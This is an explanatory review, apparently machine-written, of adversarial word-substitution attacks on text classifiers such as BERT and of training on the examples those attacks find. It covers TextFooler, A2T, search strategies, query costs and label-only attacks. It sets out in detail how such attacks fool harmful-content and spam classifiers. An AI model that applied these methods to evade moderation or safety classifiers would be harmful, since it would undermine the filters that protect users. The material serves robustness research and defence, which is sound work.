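# Training text classifiers on adversarial examples: robustness, search cost and the precision of what attacks find

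## Attacks on text classifiers and training on what they find

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Some classifiers filter spam, some sort product reviews into positive and negative, and some detect harmful posts, which is the use that *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) addresses. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. They tend to be vulnerable to small edits, often the replacement of a word or two with near-synonyms, that change the classifier's answer although a human reader would still give the text its original label. A text edited in this way is an adversarial example, and an attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples against a given model.

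Adversarial augmentation adds the texts that an attack finds to the training data, under their original labels, in the hope that the retrained classifier will stop misclassifying them and others like them. It is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case perturbations of the input's words or the model's internal vectors. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) placed most work on defences in this category. The main alternatives either control the perturbation, for instance by detecting and correcting edited words, or certify that no edit of a given kind can change the prediction.

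Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by 2026 standards. These were LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word) and BERT and RoBERTa (language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then adapted to a task). In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) cut BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. Small classifiers remain easy to fool. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), the accuracy of a word-based convolutional network, an older design, fell from 76.8% to 44.3%, 27.6% or 5.8%, depending on the attack.

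### Scores, losses, gradients and embeddings

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that learns, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use it to introduce the subject. In its bag-of-words form the model ignores word order and keeps one number, a weight, for every word in its vocabulary. A positive weight makes the word evidence for the positive class, a negative weight evidence against it. To classify a text, the model adds up the weights of the words that occur in it, together with a constant, the bias b:

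z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z into a probability ŷ that the text is positive. The model predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above one half.

Training means finding good weights. For that the model needs a measure of how wrong it is on a labelled text, and this measure is the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.70, the loss is 0.36; at 0.30 it is 1.2. The gradient is the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. In logistic regression the slope for weight wⱼ has a simple form, (ŷ − y)xⱼ, where y is the correct label written as 1 or 0. One training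 step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

new wⱼ = old wⱼ − η(ŷ − y)xⱼ

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. A step usually uses a small batch of texts, and a full pass through the training data is an epoch.

A neural network stacks many such units in layers, so a single weight no longer belongs to a single word, but it learns from a loss and a gradient in the same way. The network's input is normally an embedding for each word, which is a list of numbers (a vector) that places the word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The positions come from the contexts in which words occur, and words with similar meanings end up near each other. This makes embeddings a convenient but imperfect source of replacement words, because opposites also occur in similar contexts ("an amazing book", "a boring book") and because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, even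 synonyms are only roughly equivalent. Many attacks therefore use embeddings that researchers have adjusted to bring true synonyms closer together.

### When an edited text counts as adversarial

Jin and colleagues wrote down two formal conditions. For a classifier F, an original text X and an edited text X_adv, they require

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

so the prediction must change, and a similarity score between the two texts must stay at or above a threshold ε. Alongside the formula they set out requirements that only people can check: human readers should still give the text the same label, should find that it means the same, and should find it natural and grammatical.

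For training, the important condition is that the correct label stays the same. The formula uses similarity as a proxy for this condition instead of including it directly. This is usually reasonable, because in most tasks a text that keeps its meaning also keeps its class. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives an exception, a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" may preserve the meaning but change the correct label.

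Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, define adversarial examples differently. They begin with an attack space S(x), the set of all permitted edits of a text x, and stipulate that every edit in it preserves the label. An adversarial example is any edit in S(x) that changes the model's prediction. The model is robust on x if it classifies x correctly and S(x) contains no adversarial examples. This definition is tidier, but it still relies on a synonym dictionary and a filter to produce only edits that really do preserve the label. Ivgi and Berant also note that S(x) is normally far too large to enumerate. An attack can therefore miss an edit that a better search might find, so accuracy under attack, the share of test texts still classified correctly after an attack has tried to edit them, is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

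### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, breaks each attack down into four components. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation proposes edits, constraints reject edits that stray too far from the original, and a search method selects which edits to try and in what order. In one of the library's examples, a BERT sentiment model rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the rating to negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

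The attack behind that example is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues designed, and it shows how the components fit together:

- Its goal is any wrong label. (A targeted attack would aim for one particular wrong label.)
- Its transformation replaces a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted for synonyms, provided the neighbour is close enough.
- Its constraints require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and the new sentence to score above a threshold on a separate sentence-similarity model. It also leaves very common words such as "the" alone.
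- Its search first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's output changes, then works through the words from the most influential down. If some replacement flips the prediction, the attack keeps the flipping replacement that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label and goes on to the next word.

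TextFooler is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. A white-box attack can also use the model's parameters and gradients. Some attacks misspell words, or insert or paraphrase whole sentences, but most work on adversarial augmentation has used word replacement.

### One swap in a linear model

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a model where every word has a visible weight. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) reports weights from a logistic regression trained on reviews, including −2.592 for "boring" and −1.881 for "dull". Suppose a negative review contains "boring" and the rest of its score, including the bias, sums to +2.2. The total is −0.392, so the model correctly labels the review negative. If an attack replaces "boring" with "dull", the total rises to +0.319 and the label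 changes to positive.

| | Review with "boring" | Review with "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the word | −2.592 | −1.881 |
| Everything else | +2.200 | +2.200 |
| Score z | −0.392 | +0.319 |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.403 | 0.579 |
| Prediction | negative | positive |
| Loss, given the label "negative" | 0.516 | 0.865 |

The swap moves the score by the difference between the two weights, 0.711, enough to carry it across zero. In a linear model, each small change to the input shifts the score by a small amount, the shifts add up, and an input with many parts can be changed in many places. A review that started at −2 instead of −0.39 would need three such swaps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this point about image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Many people had attributed those classifiers' vulnerability to the nonlinearity of deep networks.

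Now the edited review goes into the training data with its original label, negative, so y = 0. The model's estimate is 0.579, and the slope for "dull" is (0.579 − 0) × 1 = 0.579. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the weight of "dull" from −1.881 to about −1.939. The weight of "boring" does not change, because the word no longer occurs in the text, so its x is 0.

Changing only the weight of "dull" would leave the score at +0.26, and the prediction would still be wrong. But the same step also subtracts 0.058 from the bias and from the weight of every other word in the review. If the review has ten different words, the score falls by eleven times 0.058, to about −0.32, and the model classifies the edited review correctly. Only one eleventh of that correction comes from "dull". The rest comes from lowering the bias and the weights of the other nine words. In a large training set, most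 of the changes to ordinary words should cancel out, because those words also appear in positive reviews, which raise their weights again, while "dull" keeps appearing under a negative label. Whether they do in practice would have to be tested.

### The training objective and when to attack

The usual objective adds the loss on attacked text to the loss on clean text. In the notation of Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

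L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

where L is the loss, A(θ, x, y) is the text that the attack returns, and α weighs the second term against the first. Yoo and Qi set α to 1. For the review in the table the sum is then 0.516 + 0.865 = 1.381, and most of it comes from the edited copy. The label y is the same in both terms.

The mixed objective comes from earlier work on images. Goodfellow and colleagues multiplied the clean loss by α and the attacked loss by 1 − α, and set α to 0.5, which also weighs the two equally (the two papers' α are not interchangeable). Their attack needed no search. It computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights, and moved every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss. On handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the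 same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain came from choosing harmful perturbations. This shortcut is not available for text, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount as a pixel can. No word is a small step from "boring" in the direction of "dull", so an attack has to try out discrete replacements.

The attack A depends on θ, so its results go out of date as the model learns. The approach that takes the least computation is to train a model, attack its training texts once, and train a new model on the original and edited texts together. Ivgi and Berant call this offline augmentation, and it was the common practice when they wrote. However, every edited text targets the old model. The new one may handle "dull" correctly and fail on "tedious", and nothing in the training data will correct that.

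At the other extreme, the attack runs in every batch against the current model. In Ivgi and Berant's version, half of each batch is training texts and the other half is new adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also kept updating their adversarial images throughout training, but each image took only one gradient computation.

Yoo and Qi train for one epoch on clean text. Before each of the next three epochs, they shuffle the data and attack texts until they have adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set, skipping texts on which the attack fails. Generating the examples before training on them is more practical because attacks on text often use additional neural networks, for example to judge sentence similarity, and these take up memory needed for training. Morris and colleagues' library also regenerates its attacked texts periodically, but it replaces the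 originals with them instead of adding them to the training set. This removes the clean term from the objective, which matters when comparing results on ordinary text.

### The case for the method

The argument for adversarial augmentation needs five premises, which can fail separately.

1. Attacked texts keep their labels. Nobody reads the edited text before it enters the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the procedure to asking for labels on new points, with the human labeller replaced by a rule that "copies labels from nearby points". Where a swap has in fact changed the class, as some swaps do, the training step pushes the weights the wrong way.

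2. Attacked texts show real weaknesses. The model errs on them by construction, but the errors are worth correcting only if they reveal something general about how it decides. Goodfellow and colleagues thought so: their attacked inputs were unlikely to occur naturally, yet they "expose flaws in the ways that the model conceptualizes its decision function". For the review above, the flaw could be that "dull" has too weak a weight, or that the +2.2 comes from words that should count for little. The attack finds the error without telling these apart, and a word to which the model reacts strongly need not be one that determines the label.

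3. Training corrects these weaknesses. A training step reduces the loss on the texts it uses, but it can do so by adjusting words that had no part in the error. The premise requires that the adjustments add up to a better classifier, and not to one that has traded accuracy on ordinary text for accuracy on edited text.

4. The correction carries over to other attacks. Yoo and Qi observed that most earlier studies had tested the retrained model only against the attack that produced its training texts, and they called the resulting gains "hardly surprising". A spammer is free to use a different attack. There is some reason for doubt in a neighbouring method, which trains a model to give synonyms similar embeddings: according to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, it helps against synonym swaps and fails against edits to characters or sentences.

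5. The search is affordable. An attack has to run the model on many candidate texts to edit a single one, a training set holds thousands of texts, and a model that keeps changing calls for new searches. The price also has to compare well with that of simpler perturbations, which might buy much of the same robustness.

How much each premise matters depends on the use. A developer who expects one known attack doesn't need transfer to other attacks, and someone who retrains a small model once a year can tolerate a slow search. Correct labels are harder to do without, because training fits the model to wrong labels on edited texts just as it does to right ones.

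## How an attack searches, and what the search costs

Researchers usually measure how much work an attack does by counting queries. A query is one run of the attacked model on one candidate text, and a query budget caps how many an attack may make. If each of the L words in a text can be kept or replaced with one of K substitutes, there are (K + 1)^L possible texts. For a ten-word sentence with 20 substitutes per word, that is about 17 trillion texts. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take more than 500 years.

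Allowing only a few edits reduces the number of possible versions, but a 40-word text in which at most four words may change still has about 15 billion. Many words have no acceptable substitute, so the true counts are lower, though still far too high to try every version of every text in a training set. Attacks therefore use heuristic searches, which try only a tiny fraction of the versions.

### Greedy search with word ranking

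TextFooler's search is the standard cheap one. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, point out that attacks of this type spend queries in two stages, first to rank the words by importance and then to try replacements. TextFooler scores each word by how far its deletion lowers the model's confidence in the correct label:

I(wᵢ) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without wᵢ)

Here F_y is the probability the model gives to the correct label y. TextFooler adds a second term if the deletion alone changes the prediction. In the linear model of the previous section, deleting "boring" from the negative review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.597 to 0.100, a drop large enough that it would put "boring" at or near the top of the ranking.

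If the review has ten words, the ranking takes one query for the original text and ten for the deletions. The attack then tries the substitutes for the top word. If there are 20, this takes 20 more queries, and if one of them changes the prediction, the search ends after 31. Otherwise, the attack moves to the next word in the ranking, and it gives up after at most 211 queries. For L words with K substitutes each, the number of queries grows in proportion to L × K, whereas in an exhaustive search it grows exponentially in L.

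The attack takes two shortcuts to reduce its search. It ranks the words once, on the unedited text, although the first replacement may change which words matter. It also never revisits a word it has replaced, so it can miss a pair of edits that works only in combination.

On long texts, ranking the words takes a large share of the queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran a greedy attack on IMDB, a collection of movie reviews that average 215 words. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a successful attack took 425 queries on average. Roughly half of those went into the ranking, because the attack deletes every word once to rank them before it tries any replacement.

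An attack with access to the model's parameters can avoid this. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding tells how strongly small changes in that embedding would affect the loss. Yoo and Qi use its size as the importance score:

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇_{eᵢ} L(θ, x, y)‖₁

where eᵢ is the embedding of word i and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute slopes. One run of the model forwards and one backwards through its layers give the scores of all the words at once, however long the text is. The scores are approximate, because the gradient describes very small movements and a replacement moves the embedding a long way. A spammer normally has no access to the parameters, but a developer who attacks their own model does.

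### Searches that keep more options open

Other searches use more queries to avoid committing to an edit too early. In each round, plain greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word, without using a ranking, and keeps the single best edit. The next round starts from the edited text. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts after each round, with b often set to 4 or 8, so an edit that looks second-best at first can still be part of the best combination.

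A genetic algorithm works on a population of edited texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tested a version with a population of 60 that evolves for at most 20 generations. To produce a new member, the algorithm picks two parents, favouring those that hurt the model most, and combines their words. It then replaces one randomly chosen word in the result with the substitute that does the most damage. Particle swarm optimisation also maintains a population, but in each iteration it considers the substitutes for every word of every member and mixes each member with the best texts found so far.

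Yoo and colleagues also worked out how the number of queries grows for each search. The table shows the values their formulas give for K = 20. These are rough upper limits, since a search stops as soon as it succeeds.

| Search | Growth in queries | Text of 10 words | Text of 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | L·K | 200 | 800 |
| Plain greedy | L²·K | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b·L²·K | 16,000 | 256,000 |
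| Genetic, 60 members, 20 generations | 60·20·K | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Particle swarm, same size | 60·20·L·K | 240,000 | 960,000 |

### A benchmark of search methods

Researchers who propose a new attack often change both the search and the permitted edits, so a higher success rate may come from a better search or simply from looser limits on edits. Yoo and colleagues cite the comparison of TextFooler with an earlier genetic attack. TextFooler filtered its edits with a sentence-similarity model, while the genetic attack used a language model, so the comparison could not show which search was better.

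The benchmark compared search methods under fixed rules. Substitutes came from embeddings adjusted for synonyms, WordNet (a database of synonyms), or HowNet (a database that breaks word meanings into basic units). Each source had its own similarity checks, set to a strict threshold of 0.9, and every substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word. The attacks targeted BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 single-sentence movie reviews, and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

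The table shows some of the results for BERT, as the attack success rate and the average number of queries.

| Search | Yelp, embeddings | Yelp, HowNet | Movie reviews, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 17.0%, 29 |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2%, 55 | 77.6%, 189 | 19.8%, 14 |
| Random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 17.6%, 12 |
| Plain greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 20.6%, 35 |
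| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 21.8%, 175 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 21.8%, 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 21.8%, 2,413 |

Beam search and particle swarm optimisation had the highest success rates overall, but gaining the last few percentage points took many more queries. On Yelp with embeddings, particle swarm optimisation had a success rate 13.5 percentage points higher than ranking by deletion and used about 107 times as many queries. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with b = 8 in 11 of 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only one.

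The source of substitute words mattered much more than the search method. On Yelp, replacing embeddings with HowNet raised the success rate of ranking by deletion from 33.7% to 91.9%, with less than twice as many queries. HowNet isn't necessarily better for training, though, because allowing more edits also means a looser definition of an acceptable one.

Yoo and colleagues then capped the queries per text, at values up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the other two datasets. On Yelp and the movie reviews, the searches that rank words did best when the cap was low. Plain greedy and beam search overtook them as the cap rose, while the two population methods lagged behind. At the very lowest caps, even a random order beat ranking by deletion, which used up its queries before trying any replacements. On SNLI, by contrast, plain greedy search with substitutes from embeddings needed 7 queries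 per success against BERT, while ranking by deletion needed 22, presumably because so few substitutes passed the filters that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words first. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for longer ones.

These success rates understate the case for using searches that need less computation in adversarial augmentation. Unlike an attacker who needs one particular text to fool the classifier, a developer with thousands of training texts can give up on a difficult one and try the next. However, these searches make cruder edits. On Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully, ranking by deletion changed 6.9% of the words and beam search changed 3.2%, with both taking substitutes from embeddings.

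The query counts in this benchmark probably understate how many queries augmentation needs, because they are averages over successful attacks. A failed attack has usually gone through its whole list of words, and a developer has to run those queries too.

### The cost of attacking a training set

AG News is a standard dataset of short news items in four classes. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended BERT on 1,000 of its test texts, with a budget of 50 queries per word. TextFooler used 317.4 queries per text on average. The training set has 120,000 texts, according to Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*. Attacking each of them once would therefore take

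120,000 × 317.4 ≈ 38 million queries

One epoch of ordinary training runs the model forwards and backwards once on each text. The backward run takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, so an epoch is equivalent to about 360,000 queries. One pass of TextFooler over the training set therefore takes as much computation as roughly a hundred epochs, while BERT needs only a few epochs of training. This estimate leaves out the separate model that checks sentence similarity. The true figure could also be higher because the 317 queries are an average for test texts, and a model may be harder to fool on texts it has already learned from.

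A developer who keeps the adversarial examples up to date needs more queries for each one as the model improves. After Li and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data, TextFooler needed 404.6 queries per AG News text, so a second pass would take about 49 million. On IMDB the average rose from 488.2 to 837.1. The attack also succeeded on fewer AG News texts, 58.9% instead of 79.6%. If the averages include failed attacks, each AG News adversarial example took about 400 queries in the first round and would take about 690 in the second.

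The time and queries that attacks need influence which experiments researchers run. Li and colleagues left genetic and particle swarm attacks out of their comparison of defences, after trials in which both were very slow and did poorly under the query limit. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets but accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts per dataset. Yoo and Qi trained on 30,000 of the 560,000 reviews in the Yelp training set. There are therefore few results for the most thorough searches on full-sized training sets.

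### A2T, an attack designed for training

Yoo and Qi designed their attack, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), to make this affordable. Its search is greedy with word ranking, as in TextFooler, but they made almost every part of it cheaper:

- It ranks the words by gradient instead of by deletion.
- It considers 20 substitutes per word, where TextFooler considers 50. Since a word's nearest neighbours never change, Yoo and Qi computed them once and stored them.
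- It checks sentence similarity with a DistilBERT model. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up 9 GB of a graphics processor's memory, and DistilBERT needs about a tenth of that.
- It changes at most 10% of the words.
- During training it makes at most 200 queries per text. For testing, Yoo and Qi raised the budget to 2,000, and they gave the other attacks in their comparison 5,000.

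The published code for *A2T*, in TextAttack, applies strict filters. A substitute must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the word it replaces, and the edited text must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. Like TextFooler, A2T also checks parts of speech and skips very common words.

Yoo and Qi timed the attack on 1,000 IMDB texts, with a BERT classifier as the target.

| Attack | Seconds for 1,000 texts | Seconds per text |
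|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 | 17.3 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 | 8.8 |
| A2T | 5,988 | 6.0 |

A2T was 2.9 times as fast as TextFooler, and three quarters of the time saved came from the gradient ranking. That fits the estimate that deletions account for about half of the queries on IMDB. Yoo and Qi do not state whether the cap of 200 queries applied in these runs, so A2T may be even faster during training.

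Even at this speed, attacking all 20,000 texts in their IMDB training set would take 33 hours, compared with four days for TextFooler on the same hardware. This is one reason they generate adversarial examples for only 20% of the texts in each epoch. When they varied the share of adversarial examples on IMDB from zero to 100%, the model trained with 20% was the most robust.

For IMDB, 20% means 4,000 adversarial examples per epoch. Failed attacks don't count towards this total, so the number of texts A2T has to try depends on its success rate. Against an ordinarily trained BERT, A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test texts. At that rate it would need to try about 9,300 texts to find 4,000 adversarial examples, which would take 15 to 16 hours. Against the adversarially trained model, it succeeded on only 12.7%, so it would need more than 31,000 texts. The training set has 20,000, and the algorithm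 stops when it reaches the end. Late in training, each epoch could therefore attack the whole training set and still fall short of the target. This is only an estimate, because Yoo and Qi measured both rates on test texts with the larger budget, but a lower budget would make the shortfall worse. Stopping at a fixed number of adversarial examples saves time mainly in the first rounds, when the model is still easy to fool.

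Gradient ranking is faster than ranking by deletion but can be less effective. In the 2020 benchmark, deletion (or the nearly equivalent method of blanking a word out) matched or beat it in 12 of 15 settings once the budget allowed for the extra queries. The largest gap in the table above is on Yelp with HowNet, 91.9% against 77.6%. With embeddings, which A2T uses, the two methods were within three points on both datasets, so A2T loses little by using the faster one.

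### Query-efficient attacks since 2023

More recent work tries to save queries at both stages of the greedy search. For the ranking, BinarySelect removes half of the text at a time, checks which half the model depends on more, and divides that half again until a single word remains. For a text of 215 words, this takes about 16 queries instead of 215. Yet when Belde and colleagues tested it on IMDB against DistilBERT, the complete attack took 484 queries per success, compared with 425 for ordinary greedy search. Those 16 or so queries find only one word, and the attack usually has to change several. BinarySelect can also overlook important words, so it ends up replacing more of them.

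Belde and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their most successful variant on long texts first looks for the sentence that matters most and then ranks its words one at a time. This lowered the average to 362 queries with almost the same success rate. They report a reduction of up to 25.82% and give the fall from 484 to 362 as an example, but 484 is the average for BinarySelect. Compared with greedy search, the reduction here is 15%. On AG News, a similar variant cut the average from 153 to 138. Against Llama 3, a much larger language model, their best variant on IMDB needed 415 queries, compared with 430 for greedy search. While using fewer queries, the attack changed somewhat more of each text, for instance 9% of the words instead of 7% on IMDB.

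Lv and colleagues' attack changes the replacement stage by recording how much each replacement lowered the model's confidence on earlier texts. When a word comes up again, a statistical test picks out the substitutes that have done significantly more damage than a reference substitute, and the attack tries only those. The attack needed 32.6% fewer queries on average. This method should suit adversarial augmentation, because a developer attacks thousands of texts that share a vocabulary, and the records become more useful with each one. But the records would go out of date as the model learns, for the same reason that the adversarial examples do.

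Several attacks from 2026 are designed for a harder setting, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label, as with many commercial systems. Without probabilities, the attacker cannot tell whether an edit has brought the attack closer to success, and a greedy search like TextFooler's has nothing to rank the words by.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of words that is enough to maintain the classifier's prediction. To test a set, it keeps those words, blanks out others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. In one example, "great" alone did not keep a short movie review positive, but "great" and "character" together did. The attack uses its queries on the candidate sets that are hardest to tell apart, then replaces the words in the chosen set with near-synonyms.

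With a limit of 100 queries per review, the attack succeeded on 47.5% of short movie reviews against BERT, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven competing methods. On the longer Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 9.7%, the same as the best competitor. At that rate, finding one adversarial example for a long review could take up to about 1,000 queries, including those from failed attempts. Fine-tuned language models were no easier to attack. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 32.1% of the movie reviews and 3.9% of the Yelp reviews.

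*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes the search more radically. It argues that greedy search wastes queries because it locks in each edit, which rules out untried combinations. Its attack starts from a heavily edited text that already fools the model and changes one randomly chosen word at a time, and it can return to the same position later. Before each query, it uses the text's quality and earlier successes to estimate whether the candidate is worth testing, and it skips most of the unpromising ones.

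Chen and colleagues observe that different attacks succeed on different texts, so they run three attacks in sequence on each text under one shared budget. They choose the sequence in advance by testing candidates on 100 texts. Seven available attacks give 210 possible sequences, so they use a genetic search for this step as well. *SEP-Attack* (2026) belongs to a family of attacks that develop their edits on models other than the target, on the grounds that query-based attacks need too many queries for real-world use.

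Little of this work on label-only attacks reduces the computation needed for adversarial augmentation. A developer who trains a classifier has access to its probabilities and gradients, so attacking it through labels alone discards useful information. Label-only attacks are more useful for testing the finished model, since they come closer to the conditions a spammer would face.

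## Robustness against the attack used in training and against others

Researchers who report that adversarial augmentation made a classifier more robust may mean any of three things. The most modest claim is that the attack used in training now succeeds less often. A broader claim, transfer, is that attacks not used in training also succeed less often. The most demanding claim is that the retrained model withstands a stronger search, with more queries or looser limits on edits than the training attack had. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a classifier can resist the attack it was trained on and still be fooled by a different attack or a longer search.

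### Old adversarial examples and fresh attacks

All three claims concern what an attacker could do to the retrained model, so testing them requires attacking that model. Reusing the adversarial examples that an attack found against the original model takes one query per text instead of hundreds, but it can make the retrained model look far more robust than it is.

The linear model of the first section shows why a fresh attack can still succeed after adversarial training. One training step brought the review with "dull" to a score of −0.32, so the new model classifies that adversarial example correctly. But the rest of the review still adds up to +1.62. If the model gives "tedious" a weight of −1.5, replacing "boring" with "tedious" brings the score to +0.12, and the attack succeeds.

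A model with no adversarial training can correctly classify most adversarial examples made against another model and still have practically no robustness. Jin and colleagues took the IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled BERT and gave them to an LSTM and a convolutional network, which classified 85.1% and 84.1% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked these two networks directly, their accuracy fell to 0.3% and 0.0%.

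Yoo and Qi ran both tests on BERT models they had trained with A2T, their fast word-replacement attack. The table compares the results for TextFooler. MR consists of single sentences from movie reviews.

| Dataset | Old adversarial examples classified correctly | Test texts on which a fresh attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0% | 34.0% |
| Yelp | 87.2% | 42.1% |
| MR | 57.6% | 9.4% |
| SNLI | 42.0% | 7.8% |

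On IMDB, the retrained model corrected nearly all of the old errors, and TextFooler still found new ones on two thirds of the reviews.

### The first retraining experiments

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced a genetic attack that fooled an LSTM on 97% of the IMDB reviews they tried. They then attacked training texts until they had 1,000 adversarial examples, added these to the 25,000 original reviews, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model correctly classified nearly 100% of the adversarial examples in its training data, but they found no gain in robustness on the test set.

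Alzantot and colleagues saw this as a sign that their attack's edits were diverse. The small number of examples may have mattered just as much. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average, so 1,000 of them took about 12 hours, and attacking the whole training set would have taken more than 12 days. They called the experiment preliminary and did not report the new model's accuracy under attack.

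Jin and colleagues reported a gain a year later, also from a preliminary experiment. They added the successful adversarial examples TextFooler found for the training texts to the original data, retrained BERT, and attacked the retrained model with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The attack also had to change more of each text, 21.0% of the words on MR instead of 16.7%. TextFooler still fooled the retrained model on most texts.

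*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* repeated the MR experiment with more models. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, and a version with much stricter limits on meaning and grammar produced 825. The researchers trained five BERT models on the original data and five on each of the two augmented sets, with different random seeds, and ran both attacks on all fifteen. They found no significant change in robustness, but results varied considerably between seeds and even between epochs of the same training run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model per dataset and seen an increase by chance.

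That is a plausible explanation for a gain of seven points on a small dataset, though nobody has shown that it is the right one. Because it is plausible, a before-and-after comparison of two single models is weak evidence, and several papers on new attacks offer little else. When Lv and colleagues retrained BERT on the adversarial examples their attack had found on MR, accuracy under that attack rose from 3.5% to 14.1%, and the number of queries it needed per text rose from 63 to 82. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) also found that adversarial training helped convolutional and recurrent networks resist their own attack. Neither result shows whether the added robustness extends to other attacks.

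### A2T training against six attacks

Yoo and Qi tested transfer directly. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on 20,000 IMDB reviews, 8,500 MR sentences, 30,000 Yelp reviews and 550,000 SNLI sentence pairs. They followed the training schedule described earlier and used three random seeds for each model. For each test they attacked 1,000 texts that the model had not trained on.

They tested the models against A2T and five other attacks. One is a variant of A2T that takes substitute words from a masked language model, which guesses a hidden word from its context. BAE also uses such a model, while TextFooler takes substitutes from embeddings, PWWS from WordNet, and the particle swarm attack from HowNet. The table gives the attack success rates for BERT after ordinary training and after training with A2T.

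| Test attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| A2T, masked-model variant | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
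| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Adversarial training lowered the success rate of A2T, the attack used in training, by between 37% and 71%, even though A2T had ten times as many queries per text in this test as in training. Some of the gain is possible without an attack. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on paraphrases they made by translating texts into German and back, and on IMDB this alone lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%.

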